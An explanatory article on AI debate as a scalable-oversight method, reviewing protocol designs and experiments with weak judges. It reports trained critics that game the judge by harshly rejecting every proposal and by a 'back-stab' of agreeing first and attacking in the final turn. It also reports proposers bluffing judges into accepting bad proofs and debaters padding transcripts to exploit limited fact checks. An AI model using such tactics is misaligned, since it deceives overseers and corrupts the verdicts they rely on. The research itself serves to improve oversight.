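The weak judge's verdicts got worse even as the proposals got better. After about 50 training steps of the four-turn debate, it began to reject far more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the four-turn version, it also learned to agree at first that the proposal appeared correct and then declare it incorrect in the final turn, which the researchers call a "back-stab" strategy. They saw similar behaviour with the stronger judge, though it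 developed more slowly.

The critic agreed at first, so the proposer had nothing to rebut. The two extra turns should have given the proposer a chance to answer criticism, but the critic saved its attack for the one turn the proposer couldn't answer.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so much correct work, because the training algorithm compares each proposal with others for the same problem. Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions, four of them right, and the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, the average reward is 0.06. Right solutions score on average 0.04 above this and wrong ones 0.04 below it, so training still favours the right ones, but the signal is weak. If the judge accepted 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, they would score 0.35 above and below the average. A judge that rejected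 everything would provide no signal.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game, that the critic gains only by getting the proposal rejected and that it speaks last. They can't separate the effects of the two because every debate had both. But speaking last probably isn't enough on its own. In the standard debates that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, the critic also spoke last, and the judge's verdicts held up, though those critics had word limits and faced a more capable judge.

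The accuracy gains are also tentative. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the proposer without a critic. They did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one. The critic's behaviour is easier to establish because the transcripts show it clearly.

### Changing the order of turns

If both sides write at the same time, neither can tailor a final statement to the other's. Barnes and colleagues adopted simultaneous turns partly because they worried about first- and last-mover advantages. This makes the debate more even, but it ends with two statements that nobody can answer, whereas a sequential debate ends with one. Both debaters have the same chance to make a late point without rebuttal, which may help a dishonest debater more than an honest one.

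A proposer and critic can't write all their statements simultaneously, because the critic has to read the proposal first. Wells and colleagues suggest making only their final statements simultaneous. In the binary-search debate, Alice would then get a closing statement, but she would write it without having seen Bob's objection about one-item lists. She could guard against objections he had already hinted at, but probably not against a completely new one.

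Giving Alice, the proposer, the last word addresses the ambush, because she can reply if Bob agrees at first and attacks later. However, she can then bluff in her final turn, as in the example of the 64-bit numbers. Kenton and colleagues found that a final rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge but gave no advantage with the standard judge.

Which side should speak last depends partly on what the judge can check alone and partly on how much harm a mistake could do. If Bob supplies two numbers whose sum overflows, a final bluff from Alice does little damage, because the judge can add them. If his objection depends on how an obscure software library behaves, the judge may believe whichever side spoke last. When a wrong program could do serious harm, it may be better to let the critic speak last and accept that some correct programs will be rejected.

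### Limiting late points

A ban on new late arguments would remove Bob's objection about one-item lists, whoever spoke last. Deciding which arguments are new is hard, though. Software can block a repeated phrase, but Kovařík and Carey point out that recognising a rephrased argument requires a judge. Recognising a new one does too. Bob could also write in his first critique that "the handling of positions is unsound" and later present almost any objection as an explanation of that claim. To prevent this, the rule would have to require him to name the faulty line and say what goes wrong there.

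The ban also needs an exception for mistakes in Alice's reply. If she falsely says that her program uses 64-bit numbers, Bob's correction is new, but he couldn't have made it earlier. If Bob finds a real bug only after reading her reply, the ban keeps the judge from hearing about it. For that reason, a ban suits a contest of skill better than a safety check. A compromise would let Bob raise a late objection only if Alice then gets a turn to answer it.

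Barnes and colleagues avoided most of this by limiting each new round to one objection that a debater had challenged, so late points about anything else couldn't be raised. But if the debaters had chosen the wrong objection, they couldn't go back to a better one.

A simpler rule would stop the particular strategy that Wells and colleagues saw. The critic would have to state at the start whether the proposal is right or wrong, and would get no reward for reversing that verdict later. Software could enforce this without understanding the argument. The critic would probably respond by attacking every proposal from the start, which would at least give the proposer something to answer. But the rule would also prevent the critic from admitting an honest change of mind.

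### Charging for turns and for bluffs

Barnes and Christiano's idea of letting debaters give up part of their score to continue can also protect against a late attack. Suppose winning is worth 1 and a debater must give up 0.05 to take another turn. After Bob's false objection, Alice has a 50% chance of winning, and she expects a reply to raise it to 85%, so she should take the turn. The debate ends when neither side expects another turn to be worth 0.05, so by the debaters' own estimates, leaving the final point unanswered changes the chance of winning by no more than about five percentage points. A smaller deduction would leave less unanswered but allow longer debates.

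Letting debaters buy extra turns works only if a reply would change the judge's mind. In Wells and colleagues' runs, the weak judge fell for emotive language, and a proposer who expected the judge to keep doing so would have had no reason to buy a turn. An honest debater also has to keep paying to answer false objections, although a dishonest one has to pay to raise each new objection.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge took a penalty for extra rounds and decided when to stop. Debaters didn't know which round would be the last, so saving an argument for the end was risky. A designer could get the same effect by setting the number of rounds at random and keeping it secret. Some debates would then stop before an honest debater had made an essential point, so the judge would need to know that the ending was random.

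Wells and colleagues also suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. But the proposer needs a turn after the last critique to do this. The proposer also has an incentive to call every critique spurious, and a judge that falls for bluffs would have trouble telling when that is true.

A slower, more reliable check after the debate could instead settle whether the critic was bluffing. Suppose a bluff raises the critic's average reward by 0.3 before any penalty, and the check covers one debate in 20. If the check always catches a bluff, the penalty has to exceed 6 for bluffing to lower the critic's average reward, since 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. Rare, heavy penalties make training noisy, and they are useful only for questions that someone can eventually settle with more time or money.

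### Revising in private

Debaters could instead finish revising their arguments before the judge reads anything. Each writes a full statement, and they exchange statements at the same time. Both then revise their own statements to correct weak points and answer the other side's arguments, and exchange them again. They repeat this until neither wants to change anything, and the judge then reads the two final statements side by side. If Bob adds the objection about one-item lists, Alice can add her 25-word answer in the next revision. A limit of, say, 10,000 words would apply to the final statements, but the private exchange could be much longer.

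If both sides stop revising their statements, neither has had the last word. But the revisions may never end. Suppose Bob has three objections and room for one, while Alice has room to answer two. Whichever two she answers, Bob switches to the third. When she drops one of her answers to make room for a reply to it, Bob switches to the objection she no longer answers. The designer eventually has to set a deadline, and both sides will then plan for the last revision as they would for a last turn.

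A pair of statements is stable when neither side can find a change that would help it. The statements can still be inaccurate, because a liar may be satisfied with a false argument that the honest debater can't refute. The judge also never sees which arguments a debater withdrew, though these might have been good clues about who was bluffing.

### Do more rounds help?

Most of these remedies add turns or depend on them, so it matters whether judges benefit from a longer exchange. Two early studies with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The 194 judges had 90 seconds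 with each story, sometimes with the quotations and sometimes with both the quotations and the arguments.

Quotations helped judges, but adding arguments to them didn't help further. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers had often chosen and careful readers considered the most tempting. Judges answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The researchers suggested that arguments might help more if each side answered the other.

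Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring writers to produce counterarguments to the existing arguments. They kept the 16 best judges from a pilot with 32, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. Under the mild payment rule, judges could expect to earn the most by abstaining if they were less than 60% sure, and under the strict rule, if they were less than 75% sure. The table shows the judges' final answers, after they had seen the second set of quotations and, in half of the conditions, the counterarguments.

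| Payment rule | What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Mild | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strict | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strict | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments made no significant difference under either rule. Under the strict rule, judges who read arguments were right 60.6% of the time before reading the counterarguments and 64.7% of the time after. But judges who saw only quotations improved almost as much on their second try, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so there is little reason to credit the counterarguments for the gain. Yet in a sample the researchers reviewed, 90% of the counterarguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly addressed the opposing argument.

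These studies are weak evidence about longer debates on technical claims. The judges could read the story themselves, which left the debaters less to add, and neither side replied to the other's counterarguments. Michael and colleagues later hid the story from the judges, let the debate continue for as long as the judge wanted, and found that debate did better than consultancy. They changed several things at once, though, so the extra rounds may not be the reason. Khan and colleagues, who also hid the story, found that using more than two rounds did not improve accuracy.

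### Rebuttals on three kinds of task

In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, which used selection instead of training, a rebuttal helped with programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, where a solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 50,000 texts. This cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment had only 28 questions. The judge, usually a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was right. The solution's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

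The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, working backwards from the end of the debate. They favoured the rebuttals with the highest scores, then the critiques that still left the solution with a low score, and finally the solutions that did best against those critiques. If someone draws *n* items at random from a pool of *N*, putting each one back, and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the item ranked *r* from the bottom is

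(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being drawn in a single draw and an 18% chance in ten. The researchers changed the number of draws, *n*, separately for each role to vary how strongly each side was optimized to win.

Selecting programming solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy, and adding a critique stopped this. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate while accuracy fell, so proposers were evidently persuading the judge to accept bad proofs.

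A likely explanation is that the judge could check some kinds of rebuttal more easily than others. Proposers defending a program were prompted to trace it on the critic's input, and those defending a puzzle solution were prompted to point to particular cells. But a proposer defending a Lean proof might say that a certain lemma exists in the library, which a judge that can write only one word cannot look up. Arcadia Alignment did not test this explanation.

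Lean was also the only one of the three tasks where debate helped less than giving a lone proposer the same number of extra thinking tokens. If the main difficulty is finding the proof, those tokens may be more useful for thinking before the solution than for debating it.

One programming problem shows how noisy a single critique can be. In its simplest version, a walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves to a random neighbour at each step, and the task is to find the average number of steps needed to visit both ends. The first step reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more on average, so the answer is 5. The proposed formula gave 6. One critic miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula matched, which left the judge with a 59% probability that the solution was right. Another miscalculated it as 4 and announced a counterexample, which brought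 the probability down to 0%. The second critic was right to reject the formula, but only by luck. A proposer with a rebuttal could truthfully point out that 4 is wrong, and a careless judge might take that as a defence of the formula.

A follow-up by a participant in the discussion of Arcadia's results suggests that much of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging out such noise. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. With ten independent critiques, random variation in the average score falls by a factor of about three. Picking out the most damaging of the critiques added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. So for some tasks, several short debates about one solution may be more useful than one long debate.

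The debaters also couldn't reason privately. A critic often had to list several supposed flaws in public, and retract some of them, before it found a real one. By then the judge had little reason to trust it. Debaters who can think privately might need fewer turns, or use the extra ones better.

### One debate or thousands

An extra turn can matter in training even if it makes no difference to a single debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that removing rebuttals left verdicts essentially unchanged, but cautions that this result does not measure their value in training, because training changes what debaters write.

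Suppose an untrained Bob makes a false objection in 2% of debates about correct programs. The objection persuades the judge 40% of the time if Alice can't reply, but only 5% of the time if she can. Adding a rebuttal changes the verdict in 0.7% of these debates, which is too small an effect for an ordinary experiment to detect. But if Bob trains without rebuttals, he learns to make a false objection every time, and the judge rejects 40% of correct programs. With a rebuttal, the judge rejects only 5% of them, even if Bob always makes a false objection.

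Arnesen and colleagues found a difference of this kind even when nobody replied. In a one-turn version of their comparison between debate and double consultancy, the judge read one speech for each answer in both formats, and was equally accurate with both at first. As training went on, the judge became more accurate with speeches by models trained to win debates than with those by models trained as lone consultants. A likely reason is that a debater had to persuade a judge who would also read the case for the other answer, so a misleading quotation was less likely to work. Arnesen and colleagues also found that judges were equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates, which by itself would suggest that the format hardly matters.

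In Wells and colleagues' four-turn debates, the critic would have misled anyone who acted on a single verdict. A developer who kept only the proposer would still have benefited from the debates, at least while the runs lasted.

Selection experiments such as Arcadia Alignment's fall between the two. They show what happens when debaters try harder to win, but the debaters can choose only from what the untrained model already writes. Suppose a model starts by agreeing and then attacks in one debate out of 10,000. A pool of 50 critiques has a 0.5% chance of containing an example. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates at every training step, so the strategy would come up about once every 20 steps, and each win would make it a little more common.

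## What a judge can check when the debate stops

After the last turn, the judge of Alice's binary search has a few hundred words of argument and perhaps the program itself. If Bob has given two positions whose sum overflows, the judge can add them to confirm it. If Alice has cited documentation that the judge can't open, the judge can only check whether her statements about it fit the rest of her case. If neither side explained how the loop ends, the judge has to accept without an explanation that it does, or leave the question open.

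| In the transcript | What the judge can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation | Compare it with the source | Whether the text around it changes its meaning |
| A failing input | Run the program on it | Whether the program has to handle that input |
| One calculation | Repeat it | Whether the question calls for that calculation |
| A derivation with gaps | Look for contradictions | Whether the missing steps are right |
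| A claim about a source the judge can't open | Compare it with the debater's other claims | Whether it is true |
| An unanswered objection | Consider whether there was room to reply | Whether a good reply existed |

Even a successful check may not show that an answer is right. In a pilot debate published by Elasky and colleagues, a Qwen model answered a problem about candy for 25 students by adding the numbers from 0 to 24, which gave 300. The sum is correct and the critic endorsed it, but 300 isn't the official answer. The critic had checked the arithmetic but not whether the problem called for that sum.

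Consistency is even weaker evidence, because a judge can easily end up checking an argument against itself. When judges in the same researchers' experiments wrongly accepted a solution to a coloured-grid puzzle, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and gone through the proposer's examples. The rule fitted those examples because the proposer had chosen them.

Judges have the hardest time assessing what nobody mentioned. In the story debates run by Michael and colleagues, 46% of the judges' mistakes came in debates where the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A judge who hadn't read the story couldn't notice the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge need read only a few bits of a transcript, but this doesn't help if the transcript lacks the information the judge needs.

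### A true quotation that misleads

Consider a program that removes people from a row. It keeps a list, `R`, of each person's neighbour on the right, and contains this line:

`R[prev_node] = next_node`

Here `prev_node` is the position of the neighbour on the left, or −1 if there isn't one. In Python, position −1 means the last item in a list. So when there is no left neighbour, the line seems to overwrite the entry of the last person in the row. A critic could explain this in about 40 words, and software would confirm that the quotation is accurate.

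But the line above it is `if prev_node != -1:`, so the program skips the assignment when `prev_node` is -1. The proposer could refute the objection by quoting that short line. If the proposer has no turn left and the judge can't see the program, the judge draws the wrong conclusion from a genuine quotation and a correct fact about Python.

The example comes from a debate published by Elasky and colleagues. Both debaters correctly said that the program worked, and the judge could see the whole program, but the judge still made up the bug and overruled them. Showing the judge the context is therefore necessary but not always enough.

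When the judge can't see the source, as in the story debates, the software that checks quotations could also show the lines around each one, without counting them towards the debater's limit. Michael and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by showing judges all the quotations in story order, which helped the judges work out how the passages fitted together.

A failing test can mislead in the same way. One task in BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, asks for a series of dates that includes both the start and end dates. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten dates, but the test accepts only nine, so a critic could truthfully say that a correct program fails the test. Elasky and colleagues ran an automated review that found problems of some kind in 646 of the tasks, and they used other collections for their main experiments.

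### When a critic helps the judge

Those experiments used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model proposed an answer. A critic, which was the same model, read the answer and chose whether to agree or disagree. The two then wrote two rounds of speeches, each with a fixed length budget. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the answer, decided whether the answer was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same answer alone.

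| Debater and judge | Task | Wrong verdicts, consultancy | Wrong verdicts, critic's opening only | Wrong verdicts, full debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 99% → 98% |
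| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairings but showed no gain for the last two, although the tests could have missed a gain of three to five points. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers. With Opus, for example, wrongly accepted answers fell from 27.7% to 18.5% of all verdicts, while wrongly rejected answers were rare in both formats.

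The researchers' main measure was macro-F1, the average of two scores:

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

A judge who accepts every answer gets a low macro-F1. If 61% of the answers are right, that judge is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the three successful pairings.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge has to test the critic's claims instead of accepting them on the critic's word. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered more. Five pairings are also a small sample for a general rule.

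Two programming debates illustrate the second condition. In one, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, *s*. Its only lower limit on *s* was *n*, but the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a case neither debater had run, and the program built a tree with a total of 5. Without the critic, the same judge had gone through the sample inputs and accepted the program.

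In the other debate, the program started with *m* = 1, doubled *m* while it was less than *n*, and printed 4*m*. The critic correctly said that the program failed when *n* = 0, where the answer should be 1, but wrongly added that it would print 0. It prints 4, because 1 is not less than 0 and so the doubling never starts. The judge could have checked this in one line but instead wrote that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

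A critic's account of what a program does is also less reliable than an input that makes the program fail. Critics wrongly objected to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates, but in less than 2% of the puzzle debates. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that lowered a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the trace. The judges had to decide whom to believe because they could only read the program, not run it.

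### How much checking the judges really did

The figures for checking deserve some scepticism. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, no human checked its labels, and the rates cover only correct verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges with a critic also scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, which is what one would expect if they usually just followed the critic.

The researchers later came to suspect this too. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) for the larger Qwen pairing was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that mislead a critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. Still, this judge did about as well as a coin toss when the critic was wrong, even though it was one of the judges that seemed to check nearly everything.

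Telling a judge to check more carefully doesn't reliably help. The original prompt told the judge to trace the program independently and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting it. Some judges responded by inventing failures, as in the program with `prev_node`. When the researchers removed these and other sceptical instructions, the larger Qwen pairing's gain from debate fell from 14 points to about 7, because the judge improved when working without a critic. With gpt-oss, the shorter prompt made the judge worse. With the original prompt and a judge as strong as the larger Qwen debaters, the gain from debate was only 3 points.

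Julian Michael, who led the story study, objects in a comment on the post that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to a debater. Debate for oversight is supposed to work when someone is trying to mislead the judge, and nobody was here. The results are best read as evidence about how judges handle honest but fallible criticism.

### Stopping after the critic's opening

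Elasky and colleagues also cut the debates off after the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases, and accuracy barely changed. The short version cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6 for the larger Qwen pairing on code.

Cutting the debate short did almost no harm in these experiments. The judge already had the whole problem and the whole answer, and no debater had been trained to exploit the missing reply. But later speeches can contain the decisive point. In the debate about the doubling program, the critic raised the case *n* = 0 in its last speech, and a more careful judge would have needed that speech to find it.

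The later post adds three pairings on competition mathematics and reports that debate did better than consultancy in five of eight pairings overall. One of these gains looks doubtful. With gpt-oss on mathematics, macro-F1 was 0.746 for full debate and 0.682 for consultancy, but 0.750 when the judge read only the solution. The critic offset the harm from the proposer's extra advocacy, but the judge did as well without either.

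### A few checks can be worse than none

In a small experiment in 2026, a judge who couldn't read the source did worse when allowed to check a few facts. A researcher had Claude write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question for three rounds. The judge could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular statement, and this oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

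The researcher ran three debates per question, 318 in all, and had two judges rule on each transcript with different numbers of checks. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The researcher then read debates that a judge had got right without checks but wrong with them. Most often, the larger judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". The smaller judge usually went wrong by asking about a true but irrelevant statement by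 the dishonest debater and taking the "yes" as support for the whole argument.

A judge who weighed the answers sensibly should not have done worse on average. Suppose a judge is 98% sure of one side after reading the debate, and the oracle answers "no" to one in ten true statements and nine in ten false ones. Even if that side's whole case depended on the statement, a "no" should lower the judge's confidence only to 84%. The larger judge evidently gave a single answer more weight than everything else it had read.

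The set-up has several flaws. The oracle's errors caused much of the harm, which a better oracle might remove. The models were about two years old, and the smaller judge often ran out of space when asking many questions. The larger judge made so few mistakes without checks that checks could hardly improve its results, which suggests that the wrong answers were too easy to spot. For the smaller judge, the rise from no checks to one could easily be due to chance. The run with 20 checks covered only 39 debates, and a judge with a true error rate of 5.3% would judge all 39 correctly about 12% of the time.

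The second cause applies well beyond this set-up, though. A dishonest debater who knows that the judge can check one or two facts has a reason to fill the transcript with true statements that don't bear on the question. A designer could counter this by letting the opponent choose which statement the judge checks, or by having the judge write down, before asking, what a "yes" would prove.

### Three turns of 100 words, with nothing to look up

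Carro and colleagues told their human judges not to consult the internet, chatbots or books, and the debaters had no verified quotations, so the judges had no way to check claims. In the debate on American policy towards supersonic flight, one side argued that the government had kept Concorde off profitable routes by banning supersonic passenger flights over its territory. The other side claimed that no reliable supersonic airliner existed: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The conclusion follows if the premise is true, and a reader who has never heard of Concorde can't tell that the premise is false.

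Looking for contradictions wouldn't have helped much either, because the rules required each debater to follow one coherent line of reasoning, even from a false belief about the whole topic.

That makes the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% more impressive. It comes from 92 of the 507 participants, who each read one debate and then answered the same question again. Of these, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. The other 415 participants took part in consultancies, group discussions or a version that asked a related question afterwards. People who started with a false belief about the general topic improved most, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right.

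Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the consultant also had 100 words per turn, so a debate contained about twice as much argument. Part of debate's advantage could come from the extra text.

Model judges varied much more. Of the five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly when the researchers gave them no prior belief. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. For small models, the order of the arguments often mattered more than their content. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The larger models had less room to improve, since most of them answered more than 84% of the questions correctly before reading anything.

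Carro and colleagues used 100 words per turn throughout, so their results don't show whether 50 words would have been enough or 300 would have been better. The questions turned on single facts rather than chains of steps, so the short turns were probably less of a handicap than they would be for a proof.

### Verdicts that admit an unfinished debate

Asking for a probability can let a judge record that a decisive step is missing. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes debates in which the judge may stay at 50% even though one debater argued much better, because that debater hasn't made a complete case. Bowman accepts that many debates will then settle nothing, as long as the verdicts the judge does reach are right.

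A human judge's confidence is some evidence that the verdict is right. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61.3% of the participants who read a debate and gave their own verdict were right. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, but only about 28% of the verdicts were that confident. People who heard a single consultant also became more confident, from 57% to 73% on average, but no more accurate. Bowman says that judges in the human story debates still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

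Model judges' confidence can be misleading. When the researchers gave groups of model judges a false belief about the topic, the judges were more confident in wrong answers that fitted the belief than in right ones that contradicted it. Keeping only their most confident verdicts would have lowered accuracy.

How a debater responds to a judge's probability depends on how the designer turns it into a score. Suppose the judge gives the debater's answer a 50% chance of being right, and a bluff would raise that to 90% if it succeeds and lower it to 10% if the opponent exposes it. If the debater's score is the probability itself, bluffing raises the expected score whenever it succeeds more than half the time. Michael and colleagues instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability, which drops steeply as the probability nears zero. Under that rule, the bluff has to succeed more than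 73% of the time to raise the expected score.

A drawback of the logarithm is that the game is no longer zero-sum. The debaters' combined score is highest when the judge stays at 50%. If training rewarded that combined score, two copies of one model could learn to leave every question undecided.

When several models judge a debate, their disagreement can also signal that the debate is unfinished, but only if someone records their votes before they talk. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied models that discuss whether a program is correct and then vote. A rule that overrode close votes improved accuracy slightly when applied to the first votes. After one round of discussion, there were no close votes left to override.

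### "Unresolved" and a further round

Some designs let the judge rule for neither side. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an adjudicator scores each challenge and each rebuttal, and the verdict is "unresolved" if the scores differ by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a challenge that scores 0.62 and a rebuttal that scores 0.58 would leave the point open. This rule catches arguments that seem equally good, but it can miss an incomplete one. If a confident bluff scored 0.9 and an honest reply cut short by the word limit scored 0.6, the adjudicator would rule for the bluff.

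*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) leaves a dispute unresolved only as a last resort. Models challenge each other's answers, and a panel of other models votes on each challenge. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise people review the disputed claim, and if they can't settle it either, the episode is dropped and neither side scores.

Dropping an unresolved debate gives the losing side a way out, even though it seems fair. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and an unresolved debate 0.5. A debater who expects only a 20% chance of winning would rather confuse the judge than get a ruling. If an unresolved debate is worth only 0.2 to each side, far fewer debaters gain by stalling. But an honest proposer whose proof doesn't fit within the word limit then gets only 0.2 for admitting it, and has more reason to pretend the proof is complete.

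The designer can also put the burden of proof on one side. If an unresolved claim counts as a loss for Alice, the proposer, she has to make her case easy to check, and Bob gains by making it look muddled. If it counts as a loss for Bob, Alice gains by being obscure. The benchmark partly addresses this by letting a model challenge an answer for being obscure as well as for being wrong, so an answer nobody can follow can lose outright.

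The judge can ask for another round instead of giving up. Judges could do this in Michael and colleagues' debates, and the debaters could see the judge's current probability. A debater who was behind knew to change their approach, while one who was ahead had a reason not to raise anything new. Simply letting judges ask questions made no significant difference in preliminary experiments by Elasky and colleagues or in Khan and colleagues' story debates.

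Asking for one particular missing step might help more, but it matters who picks the step. Say Alice has left out ten steps and one of them is false. If the judge asks for one at random, there is a 90% chance of missing the false step. If Bob knows which step is false and can choose, he will expose it, provided the judge can recognise the error once it is written down. Bob could also use such requests to wear down an honest Alice, so the rules would have to penalise him for each step she supplies correctly.
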